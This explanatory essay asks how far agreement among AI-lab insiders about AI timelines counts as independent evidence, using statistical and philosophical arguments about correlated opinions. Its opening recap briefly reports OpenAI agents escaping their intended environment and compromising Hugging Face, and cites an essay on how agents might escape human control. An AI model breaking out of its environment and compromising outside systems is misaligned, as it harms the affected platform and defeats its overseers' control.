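# How much independent evidence do agreeing employees of an AI lab provide?

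## Why does it matter whether insiders judge independently?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some employees use models that the public has not yet seen, and many of them say that very powerful AI is close. Governments, investors and other outsiders cannot see those models, so they have to decide how much weight to give such statements. When many employees say much the same thing, whether each statement counts as further evidence depends on how they came to agree.

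Several AI lab insiders issued warnings in September 2026. On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described in an essay how AI agents might escape human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* covered all four. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast only hours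 before Coxon's post. A few days later Joe Benton, formerly a manager at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026).

That makes six people from two companies in roughly a week. Hubinger was answering Coxon, and all six spoke in the weeks after news that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader who has heard all six may therefore have considerably fewer than six independent reasons for concern.

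Suppose ten people read the same thermometer and each reports 31 degrees. Their agreement shows that nobody misread it, but not that the thermometer is right. It may be accurate, but if it runs four degrees high, all ten people are wrong by four degrees, and an eleventh reader would be too. One person with a second thermometer would add more evidence than a hundred more readers of the first.

Employees of a lab can also share a single source of evidence. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki says the company had been posing open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year. After an upgrade, staff saw solutions appear "one after another in a single Slack thread". Everyone who followed the thread saw the same event. If fifty of them then shortened their forecasts, an outsider who hears from all fifty has learned about one model's results in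 mathematics, along with fifty opinions on what those results imply for other fields. The implications are less certain than the results. Pachocki thinks a similar jump is plausible in deep learning research, but concedes that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

### Insiders, forecasts and independence

An insider is a current or recent employee of a frontier lab who has seen unreleased models or results. A senior manager who has seen neither does not qualify.

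A timeline forecast states when, and with what probability, AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many public remarks lack at least one of these parts. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on 1 December 2026 that the public's expectations of AI would look completely different by the end of 2027. His prediction has a date, but no probability and no checkable level of ability. In November 2026, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, which could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

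Two judgments are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one tells you nothing more about the other. Say the room is really at 27 degrees, and Ana and Ben each carry a thermometer of their own. Learning that Ana's shows 29 does not help anyone guess what Ben's shows. If both read the dial on the wall, Ana's 29 gives away Ben's. In symbols, with A and B for the two judgments and T for the truth:

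P(A and B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T)

The words "once the truth is fixed" matter because two good forecasters will often agree simply because both are responding to the same facts. Their agreement alone is therefore no sign that one has influenced the other. A tendency to err in the same direction is the sign of dependence.

Whether insiders judge independently can greatly change how much their agreement should move a listener. Suppose an insider would say "before 2030" with probability 0.8 if powerful AI will arrive before 2030, and with probability 0.4 if it will not. One such statement doubles the odds of an early arrival, so a listener who began at 20% should move to about 33%. Ten conditionally independent statements double the odds ten times, a factor of 1,024, and should move the same listener past 99%. If nine of the ten insiders are repeating the tenth, the odds double only once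 and the listener should stay at 33%, despite hearing the same ten statements. Real groups lie somewhere between these extremes, and a formula for correlated opinions can give a rough estimate of where.

### What insiders and outsiders forecast in 2026

In *Import AI 455*, the 4 May issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model could train its own successor with no human involved. If pressed for a 2027 figure, he wrote, he would say 30%. He added that if no model can do this by the end of 2028, the current technical approach probably has some fundamental deficiency.

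OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported strong progress towards the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI attached no probability to this target, and a company can set a target to motivate people as well as to predict. By its own measurements, OpenAI did reach its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

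The two statements are not fully independent, even though they come from rival firms. Clark's essay lists OpenAI's research-intern goal among its reasons to expect progress, so anyone who adds OpenAI's plans to Clark's forecast counts part of the evidence twice.

Outside the labs, one panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, almost exactly when Clark was writing. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that

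- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

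Part of the large gap between the panel's forecast and Clark's 60% by 2028 comes from their different definitions. A model that trains its own successor inside a company's data centre would meet Clark's definition, but it would fail the panel's test if the company kept it off the market or if it cost six times as much as the people it replaced. Secret knowledge can't explain all of the remaining gap, because Clark says he relies mainly on public papers, benchmarks and products, which the panel's experts could also have studied. So his disagreement with outsiders is largely about how to interpret public evidence.

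The panel has weaknesses too. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. This was only about 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. That gives some reason to suspect that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress, although a single benchmark result does not show that 2050 is wrong.

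By late autumn, some predicted dates had moved even closer. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, was conceivable as soon as 2027, but he gave no probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, a blogger outside the labs, put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at below 50%, though not far below. That is bolder than Clark's figure in May, so short timelines are not limited to lab employees.

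### A forecast, a warning and a signature

People who tally insider opinion often add up statements of different kinds. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a judgment about danger, and it implies little about dates. He must think there is at least a 10% chance of sufficiently capable AI within ten years, but he could still think it will probably arrive much later. Coxon's charge that the companies are gambling with people's lives is about their behavior, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 could make it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, but their subject was whether the models are safe to release, which also implies little about dates.

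Supporting a policy is even less like making a forecast. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits on how capable their models may become until they can monitor them better. A colleague might sign such a demand because she expects a dangerous model next year, because she has no idea when one will come and wants insurance, or because she wants rivals to carry the same burden as her own employer. Her signature doesn't show which reason she had. Expecting fast progress doesn't commit anyone to supporting restraint, either. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

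So the six people who spoke in September can't simply be counted as insiders who think AGI is near. Aidan Clark wrote that he was not sure whether things were moving too fast. The people who choose to give warnings may also differ from their colleagues. During an earlier wave of warnings in February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without damaging society or causing heavy job losses.

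### How people come to agree

Suppose a hundred insiders make the same proper forecast, say a 60% chance of an automated AI researcher by 2028. They could have reached it in several ways.

- Each of them worked it out separately, and they agree because they are right. Insiders have plenty to go on. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to the company, and so had many chances to watch the models succeed and fail on his or her own tasks.
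- They share information. All of them saw the same internal result, as with the mathematics thread, and drew the obvious conclusion. Each may have reasoned well, and yet a flaw in that one result would mislead them all.
- They copied. A researcher who works on chip efficiency and has never thought hard about timelines may take over the date that a respected colleague gives. This is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but it adds a voice without adding evidence.
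- Leaders set the tone and loyalty does the rest. Once a company has announced March 2028, that date becomes the natural one for its staff to repeat, and a doubter may seem to be doubting the team.
- Pay and secrecy shape what people say. Employees who hold shares gain when the world believes in the company's progress, and confidentiality rules can keep an unimpressed employee from explaining what failed.

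People who expect fast progress are also more likely to join a lab. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests there may be a similar selection effect at the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users seem unusually interested in AI.

The shared forecast can still be correct if people reached it by these routes. Several routes can affect one person in the same week. For example, she might read the thread, hear the chief scientist's interpretation of it, discuss it at lunch and own stock. An outsider hears only her final date and can't tell from it which routes influenced her.

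### How many sources, and how good is each?

How many distinct sources a set of statements draws on is therefore a separate question from how good each source is. A source's quality depends on what the person could see, how well she judges, and whether she says what she thinks. One insider who has tested an unreleased model for a month may deserve more weight than twenty outsiders who have read the press coverage. But if a hundred colleagues agree with her after seeing only her summary, they are not a hundred more independent sources.

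Pay can reduce both reliability and independence, so the two are easy to confuse. One researcher's shares may bias her judgment upwards, which makes her a less reliable source. If a hundred colleagues hold the same shares and lean the same way, their errors are also correlated, so they amount to fewer than a hundred independent sources.

The same distinction applies to a METR report from inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, after which many forecasters shortened their timelines. thezvi was impatient with them because, in his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had already said as much about their internal pace, and forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier if they believed the companies. That complaint has force if the companies' own word was already good evidence. But the forecasters had a reason to wait. Although METR's staff relied on Anthropic's measurements and so did not supply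 wholly new evidence, they could check those measurements without being Anthropic employees. Another statement from Anthropic's own staff could not have provided that outside check.

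## How many independent opinions are a hundred correlated ones worth?

If the errors of a hundred colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts. The same is true for a thousand such colleagues. Both results follow from the formula for the variance of an average.

### The variance of an average

When people forecast a number, such as the year in which an AI model will first train its own successor, each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the true answer. The variance of the error, σ², is the average squared error over many questions of the same kind, and its square root, σ, is the size of a typical error. The error correlation, ρ, is the degree to which people's errors go in the same direction on the same question. It is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's,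 and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

Assume that all n people in a group have the same σ², that every pair has the same ρ, and that nobody leans early or late in the long run. The error of the group's average is then the average of the n errors. Squaring that average produces n² products. Of these, n multiply a person's error by itself, and they average σ². The remaining n(n − 1) multiply the errors of two different people, and they average ρσ². Hence:

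variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent people ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/n. The effective number of opinions, m, is the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as the correlated set. Setting σ²/m equal to the variance above gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m rises towards 1/ρ and never passes it.

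Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster typically misses by 4 years, giving a variance of 16, and that ρ is 0.5. The average of ten independent forecasts would have a variance of 1.6 and typically miss by 1.3 years. With ten colleagues, the average has a variance of 16 × 5.5 / 10 = 8.8, typically misses by about 3.0 years and is worth 1.8 independent forecasts. With two hundred colleagues, the variance is 8.04, the typical miss is about 2.8 years and the average is worth 2.0 independent forecasts, so the extra 190 people reduce the typical miss by less than two months.

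The ceiling exists because each person's error has two parts. One is common to the whole group and has a variance of ρσ², here 8. The other is personal and also has a variance of 8. Personal errors cancel as more forecasts are averaged, because some are too early and others too late. Averaging doesn't reduce the common error, because it is the same in every forecast.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people | Ceiling |
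|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation that most people would call negligible matters in a large group. At 0.01, a hundred people lose half their number.

The formula also gives a rough answer for the listener who began at 20% and doubled the odds with each independent statement. If ten insiders count as 1.8 independent ones, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.5 and the listener ends near 47%, compared with 33% after a single statement. The answer is rough because the formula is for numerical estimates, not yes-or-no statements.

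Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same equivalence by asking how uncertain a decision maker remains after consulting several experts. They focused mainly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several experts' errors at once, because it is easy to work with and often a reasonable approximation. The normal distribution fits timeline forecasts less well, since a forecast can be seventy years too late but hardly seventy years too early. Clemen and Winkler also found that, for someone who has to act on the information, the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information.

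### Several labs

Employees of different labs probably share less than employees of the same lab, so a single ρ is too crude for the whole industry. Suppose 200 people work at four labs, 50 at each, and take an illustrative ρ of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.2 between people at different labs. Each employee's error has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the errors of 49 colleagues, and 0.2 with those of 150 people at other labs, for a total of 1 + 24.5 + 30 = 55.5. The effective number of independent opinions is therefore 200 / 55.5 = 3.6. If individuals typically miss by 4 years, the variance of the average is 16 × 55.5 / 200 = 4.44, and the average typically misses by 2.1 years.

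In general, for L labs with s employees each, a correlation of a inside a lab and b between labs:

m = Ls / (1 + (s − 1)a + (L − 1)sb)

On these figures, one employee from each of the four labs gives 2.5 effective opinions, and 200 employees of a single lab give fewer. Adding more people from the same four labs cannot raise the total above 3.64, but adding fifty from a fifth lab would raise it to 3.8. The six people who issued warnings in September 2026, three from each of two companies, would have counted as 2.3 effective opinions if they had all forecast the same quantity.

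Opinions at different labs are probably at least somewhat correlated, since researchers at every lab read the same published papers and some, like Clark, consider a rival's plans.

### Why experts' judgments correlate

People need not talk to one another for their judgments to move together. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who all see the same cues, such as medical tests or economic indicators. Each expert gives every cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and makes some random error. Five things then determine the correlation between two experts' opinions:

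- how strongly the cues correlate with one another,
- how many cues there are,
- how similar the two experts' weights are,
- how unequally each expert weights the cues, and
- how much random error each expert makes.

The first three raise the correlation and the last two lower it. Over most of the realistic range, correlation among the cues has more effect than the experts' weights. In one simulation, four groups of 1,000 imaginary experts weighted the same eight cues by different rules, and the differences in weighting had little effect on how closely their opinions agreed.

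Broomell and Budescu then tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who valued players from four or five statistics without seeing the players' names. In the group whose statistics were most closely related (average correlation 0.74), the experts' judgments correlated at 0.88. In the group whose statistics were least related (0.27), the judgments correlated at 0.61. The model correctly ranked all four groups by how strongly their judgments correlated. The sample was very small, but the experimenters controlled what each person could see, which nobody can do for the staff of a lab.

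A lab researcher might base her forecast on benchmark scores, colleagues' demonstrations and her own experience using models at work. All of these come from the same few models, so they are likely to rise and fall together. Two colleagues can therefore disagree about whether benchmarks deserve more weight than daily experience and still make nearly the same forecast.

The same analysis can help decide whom to ask next. Broomell and Budescu report Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can help more than adding the expert with the best individual record. In their own model, an extra judge usually helps more than an extra cue if the new cue is as closely related to the old ones as they are to each other. That advantage shrinks once a group is near its ceiling. If a hundred people have all watched one model solve mathematical problems, asking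 another colleague would add little, but a controlled experiment on whether the model speeds up research might add a good deal.

### Why agreement on one question cannot reveal ρ

Broomell and Budescu list studies that found high correlations between experts' opinions: 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its number of advertising pages, their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. These are all correlations between opinions, but the ceiling on accuracy depends on correlations between errors.

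Opinions can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent. Imagine a hundred forecasters answering questions whose true answers have a variance of 9. Each forecaster gives the true answer plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Any two forecasters' opinions then have a correlation of 0.9, because both are usually close to the truth. Putting 0.9 into the formula would reduce the hundred to 1.1 effective opinions. But because their errors are uncorrelated, their average has an error variance of only 0.01, as one would expect from a hundred independent people.

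Accuracy probably does not explain all the agreement in the published figures. Broomell and Budescu calculated the minimum correlation between two experts that the quality of the cues alone would produce. In their examples with eight cues, this minimum never exceeded 0.5, and the correlation their model predicted was always well above it. They conclude that the idea that experts correlate highly just because they are highly accurate has only weak support.

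An observer cannot calculate a correlation from forecasts on a single question that nobody can yet answer. The observer can see only how far the forecasts are spread, and this spread reflects only personal errors, because a common error moves every forecast by the same amount. The expected variance among the forecasts is σ²(1 − ρ), so a small spread can come from a small σ or a large ρ.

Suppose a hundred employees predict when an automated AI researcher will arrive, and their dates have a standard deviation of one year. If each employee is typically off by one year and their errors are independent, their average would typically be off by about five weeks. If each is typically off by five years and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.96, their average would typically be off by nearly five years. The dates would have the same spread in both cases, so you couldn't tell from the dates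 alone which case you were in.

Estimating ρ requires the same people's forecasts on many questions whose answers are now known. Subtracting the true answer from each forecast gives that person's error, and ρ measures how closely different people's errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate. If the true correlation between two people's errors is 0.5, a sample of twenty questions will commonly give anything from about 0.1 to about 0.8. For a large group, an estimate of 0.1 implies a ceiling of about ten independent opinions, while 0.8 implies a ceiling of little more than one. A constant bias has to be estimated separately, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together. If everyone is always three years too early, the average will be three years too early however many people contribute.

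Lab employees' public statements do not provide such a record. The deadlines for Clark's forecast and OpenAI's automated-researcher target have not passed, and OpenAI's research-intern goal was a single target that the company judged for itself. To estimate ρ, researchers would need dated forecasts from many employees on many questions that outsiders can settle, such as what future models will score on public tests. The values of 0.5 and 0.2 used here are therefore assumptions.

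### Few independent opinions can still be strong evidence

The effective number, m, counts opinions in units of one typical member of the group, so it doesn't measure how accurate that member is. The precision of the group's average is m/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of one member's error, so a small σ can make up for a small m.

Suppose one internal test, read correctly, predicts when some ability will arrive with a typical error of one year. If a hundred employees read the test and repeat the date it implies, they count as one opinion with a variance of 1. Outside the lab, 25 independent forecasters have only public information and typically miss by six years, so their average has a variance of 36/25 = 1.44. The employees' shared date is more accurate on average, and it would take 36 independent outsiders to match it.

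The comparison favours the outsiders by assuming that their errors are independent, although they too read the same papers and benchmark reports. At ρ = 0.2, the 25 outsiders would count as only 4.3 independent ones, and no number of outsiders could match the insiders. The example also assumes, in the insiders' favour, that the test is accurate to within a year. All hundred employees would share any larger error.

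### Goldman's followers

Philosophers have also approached the problem by asking what a layperson should do when experts disagree and more of them are on one side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman proves why the followers' agreement shouldn't count as additional evidence, even though each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru.

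He starts from Bayes' rule, according to which a piece of evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis H by a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. When the evidence is that two people, X and Y, both believe H, the ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

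The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is the evidence Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether or not H is true, so the second factor is 1/1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

The argument also holds for a colleague who doesn't always follow X. If they follow X 80% of the time, or 40%, the second factor is still 1 as long as that percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. An example is an employee who accepts the chief scientist's date on most days and ignores it on others, for reasons unconnected with whether it is correct.

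A colleague's agreement with an insider adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the insider is right than when the insider is wrong. Suppose that an insider's statement doubles the odds that a claim is true, and that a colleague would endorse the statement with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds by another 1.5. Goldman describes two ways a colleague can meet this condition. She can reach her view independently of the insider, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or she can start from the insider's reasons, look for flaws the insider overlooked, and agree only after failing to find a serious one. So people who have influenced each other can still provide some separate evidence.

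The proof also shows a limit of the effective-number formula, which assumes that all the opinions are equally accurate. Suppose a colleague takes the chief scientist's date and randomly adds or subtracts a year or two. Their errors are imperfectly correlated, so the formula would count the pair as more than one opinion. But her random changes make her date less accurate, and it adds no information for anyone who already has the chief scientist's.

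John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing about how experts formed their opinions may treat those opinions as independent until there is evidence of a connection. Each additional expert who agrees would then count as further evidence by default. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. His reply is especially plausible for people who share an employer, internal data and a chief scientist.

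### Do followers ever add evidence?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's principle that a dependent opinion is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady still thinks the principle is close to an important truth, which he draws from economists' work on informational cascades, in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. He ends with a qualified defence of counting heads.

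Jennifer Lackey developed a more detailed objection in 2013, which Barnett (2019) sets out in *Belief Dependence* using a logic exam. Beth and Chad give one answer and Anna gives the opposite one. All three are about equally good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey disputes the seemingly obvious conclusion that Chad's answer adds nothing, arguing that it depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning, their answer is better than one nobody had checked. If he only satisfied himself that Beth was reliable, his copying is still evidence of her reliability. If he would have copied from anybody, he is irrational and no longer the equal of the other two, so his answer deserves little weight for that reason alone.

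The case in which Chad checks only Beth's reliability is the most relevant to labs, where an engineer may have no view on timelines but a well-founded view on which colleagues to trust. Suppose a listener gives H a 50% chance before hearing from Beth, and thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Beth's endorsement of H raises its probability to 70%. Chad has never looked at the problem, but he knows Beth, and he backs good judges 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time. If he backs her, the listener's probability for H should rise to 80%, so Lackey is right that a follower of this kind contributes something.

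Chad's contribution is consistent with Goldman's proof. He is more likely to back Beth when she is a good judge, and she is more likely to be a good judge if her answer is true. He is therefore slightly more likely to back her true answers than her false ones, which is all the proof requires. A second colleague who vets Beth in the same way raises the listener's confidence to 86%, but no number of such colleagues can raise it above 90%. They can only establish that Beth is a good judge, and a good judge is still wrong one time in ten.

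Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate another part of Lackey's case with two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. A novice who hears from both has more reason to accept the conclusion than one who hears from only one of them, because each expert used her own expertise to assess the book. This seems correct for errors of interpretation, but false data in the book would mislead both experts equally.

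Barnett answers the last part of Lackey's argument, which concerns blind copying. Lackey treats two people as equals if they are equally likely to be rational. Another common view treats them as equals if they are equally likely to be accurate, and a copyist is exactly as accurate as his source. On that view, we still need a principle about dependence to explain why the copyist's opinion adds nothing.

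He also offers a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, while millions of other people tell it from how they strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. A bystander should be about evenly divided, because once one person has applied the strut method, everyone else who uses it is certain to give the same answer. In Barnett's own account, which builds on this case, one opinion depends completely on another if learning the second would let you predict the first with certainty. This test is useful for lab staff, because fifty researchers who extend the same trend line on the same chart will get the same date even if they have never met.

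### Juries with an opinion leader

Condorcet's jury theorem offers another way to examine how much a group can tolerate its members following one another. It concerns a yes-or-no question on which each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If the votes are conditionally independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If everyone in the group of 101 copies the same member, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

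*Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (David Estlund, 1994) argues that common influences, such as the influence of an opinion leader, do not automatically destroy the independence that the theorem needs, and that under some conditions deference makes individual voters more accurate without destroying it. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, 2013) argues that voters nearly always share influences that break the classical theorem's independence condition. It proves a weaker result from premises that Dietrich and Spiekermann consider defensible: large groups do better than small ones, but they remain fallible.

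Suppose, for example, that a leader is right 80% of the time and each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time when judging alone. Each voter separately follows the leader with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgment. Given the leader's opinion, the votes are independent, so we can calculate the majority's accuracy when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong, then average the two with weights of 80% and 20%.

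If voters follow the leader one time in ten, each is right 62% of the time, slightly more often than before. When the leader is wrong, each is still right 54% of the time, so a large enough group will almost certainly outvote the leader. With 101 voters the majority is right about 96% of the time, and with more voters this approaches certainty. If voters follow the leader more than one time in six, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the leader is wrong, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to repeat the leader's mistake.

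If voters follow a leader half the time, each voter's accuracy rises to 70%, but the majority's falls to 80%. In a lab whose employees behaved this way, the majority would be almost exactly as reliable as the chief scientist, whether the lab employed a hundred people or ten thousand.

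## What happens when colleagues see the same evidence and talk about it?

Employees of a lab can come to agree without following a leader, because they test the same models, read the same things and talk to one another every day. Their conversations spread evidence but also make it easy to lose track of where it came from.

### What the staff of one lab share

Shared information is evidence that several forecasters all have. Examples are the thread in which OpenAI's staff watched a model solve open mathematical problems and any unreleased model that a whole company uses for its daily work.

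When a lab narrows its research, its staff see more of the same evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the lab has organised itself more tightly around improving and commercialising its Gemini models. In the year to July 2026, it reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, some of them to Gemini projects. A researcher who used to judge AI progress by protein predictions sees much the same evidence as her new colleagues once she moves to Gemini. DeepMind also holds back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, during which its staff have evidence that outsiders lack.

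Colleagues often read the same things too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. That June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that people inside the AI companies were reading it widely. Axios gave no numbers and named no company, and reading a scenario doesn't mean believing it. Still, a scenario like this can bring opinions back to the companies they came from. Former OpenAI employees helped write *AI 2027*. It drew on experience at OpenAI and feedback from experts, and it cited predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. An OpenAI engineer who shortens her forecast after reading it is responding partly to her former colleagues and her own chief executive. The trend extrapolations and war games behind the scenario may be new to her, but she has learned less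 than if strangers had written it.

Secrecy inside a company limits what colleagues share. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff working on it had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in common areas of the office. Such barriers make the opinions of different teams more independent, but they also mean that out of a hundred insiders, only a handful may have seen the most important result.

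### Moves between labs

People also take evidence and opinions with them when they change employers. Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A year earlier, SignalFire, a venture capital firm, had found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025).

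Some researchers change labs in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Others return to a former employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) covered Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, who was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

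People who move between labs bring friends, habits of thought and a memory of what their old employer's unreleased models could do, which probably makes opinions at different labs more alike. In the earlier illustration of 200 people at four labs, raising the correlation between labs from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the effective number of opinions from 3.6 to 2.8. But someone who has used the unreleased models of two labs can compare them, and a colleague who has known only one lab can't. She may be a better source than most, even if her arrival makes her new colleagues less independent of her old ones.

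### Counting one demonstration three times

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will automate her lab's research by 2028. She then learns that an internal model has completed a week-long research project without help. She thinks this result is three times as likely if AI will automate the research by 2028 as if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises her probability to 25%.

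In fact she heard about the demonstration from three colleagues in the same week. If she treats each mention as a new piece of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 three times:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%

Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as several because several people repeat it. A listener is unlikely to make this mistake if three colleagues describe the same demonstration in the same words. But one might say that a model ran a whole project on its own, another that he has dropped his plans for a long research programme, and a third that he now expects automated research by 2028. The listener may take these for three separate pieces of evidence, when they all come from the same demonstration.

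A colleague who had checked the demonstration for serious flaws before mentioning it would still add a little evidence of his own, which is consistent with Goldman's argument.

An outsider can then repeat the error on a larger scale by treating the employees as independent judges. If a hundred employees have each reached 75% in this way, the outsider is counting one demonstration three hundred times.

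### Do people notice the repetition?

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people double count even when they know exactly how the repetition arises. The participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others, so they could work out what B, C and D had estimated. Both groups therefore had the same information and should have given the same answers.

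In one task the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Simply averaging those numbers gives 9.88, which puts too much weight on A's estimate of 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The mistake happened to bring people closer to the truth in this task, but across the ten tasks it pulled their answers towards A's estimate. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine tasks, and at the normal stakes the second group earned about €2.70 less per person, almost half of what participants typically made from their guesses.

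Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for removing the repetition completely, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 for the group that saw averages and 0.05 for the group that saw the original estimates, according to their online appendix. Most people in the first group either removed the repetition almost completely or ignored it almost entirely. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error. In two variants, the medians were only 0.24 and 0.39, so the typical size of the effect is uncertain.

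Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. With only two computers and one average, the median score fell to zero. Working with both kinds of information drew participants' attention to the difference, and the vast majority then gave rational answers.

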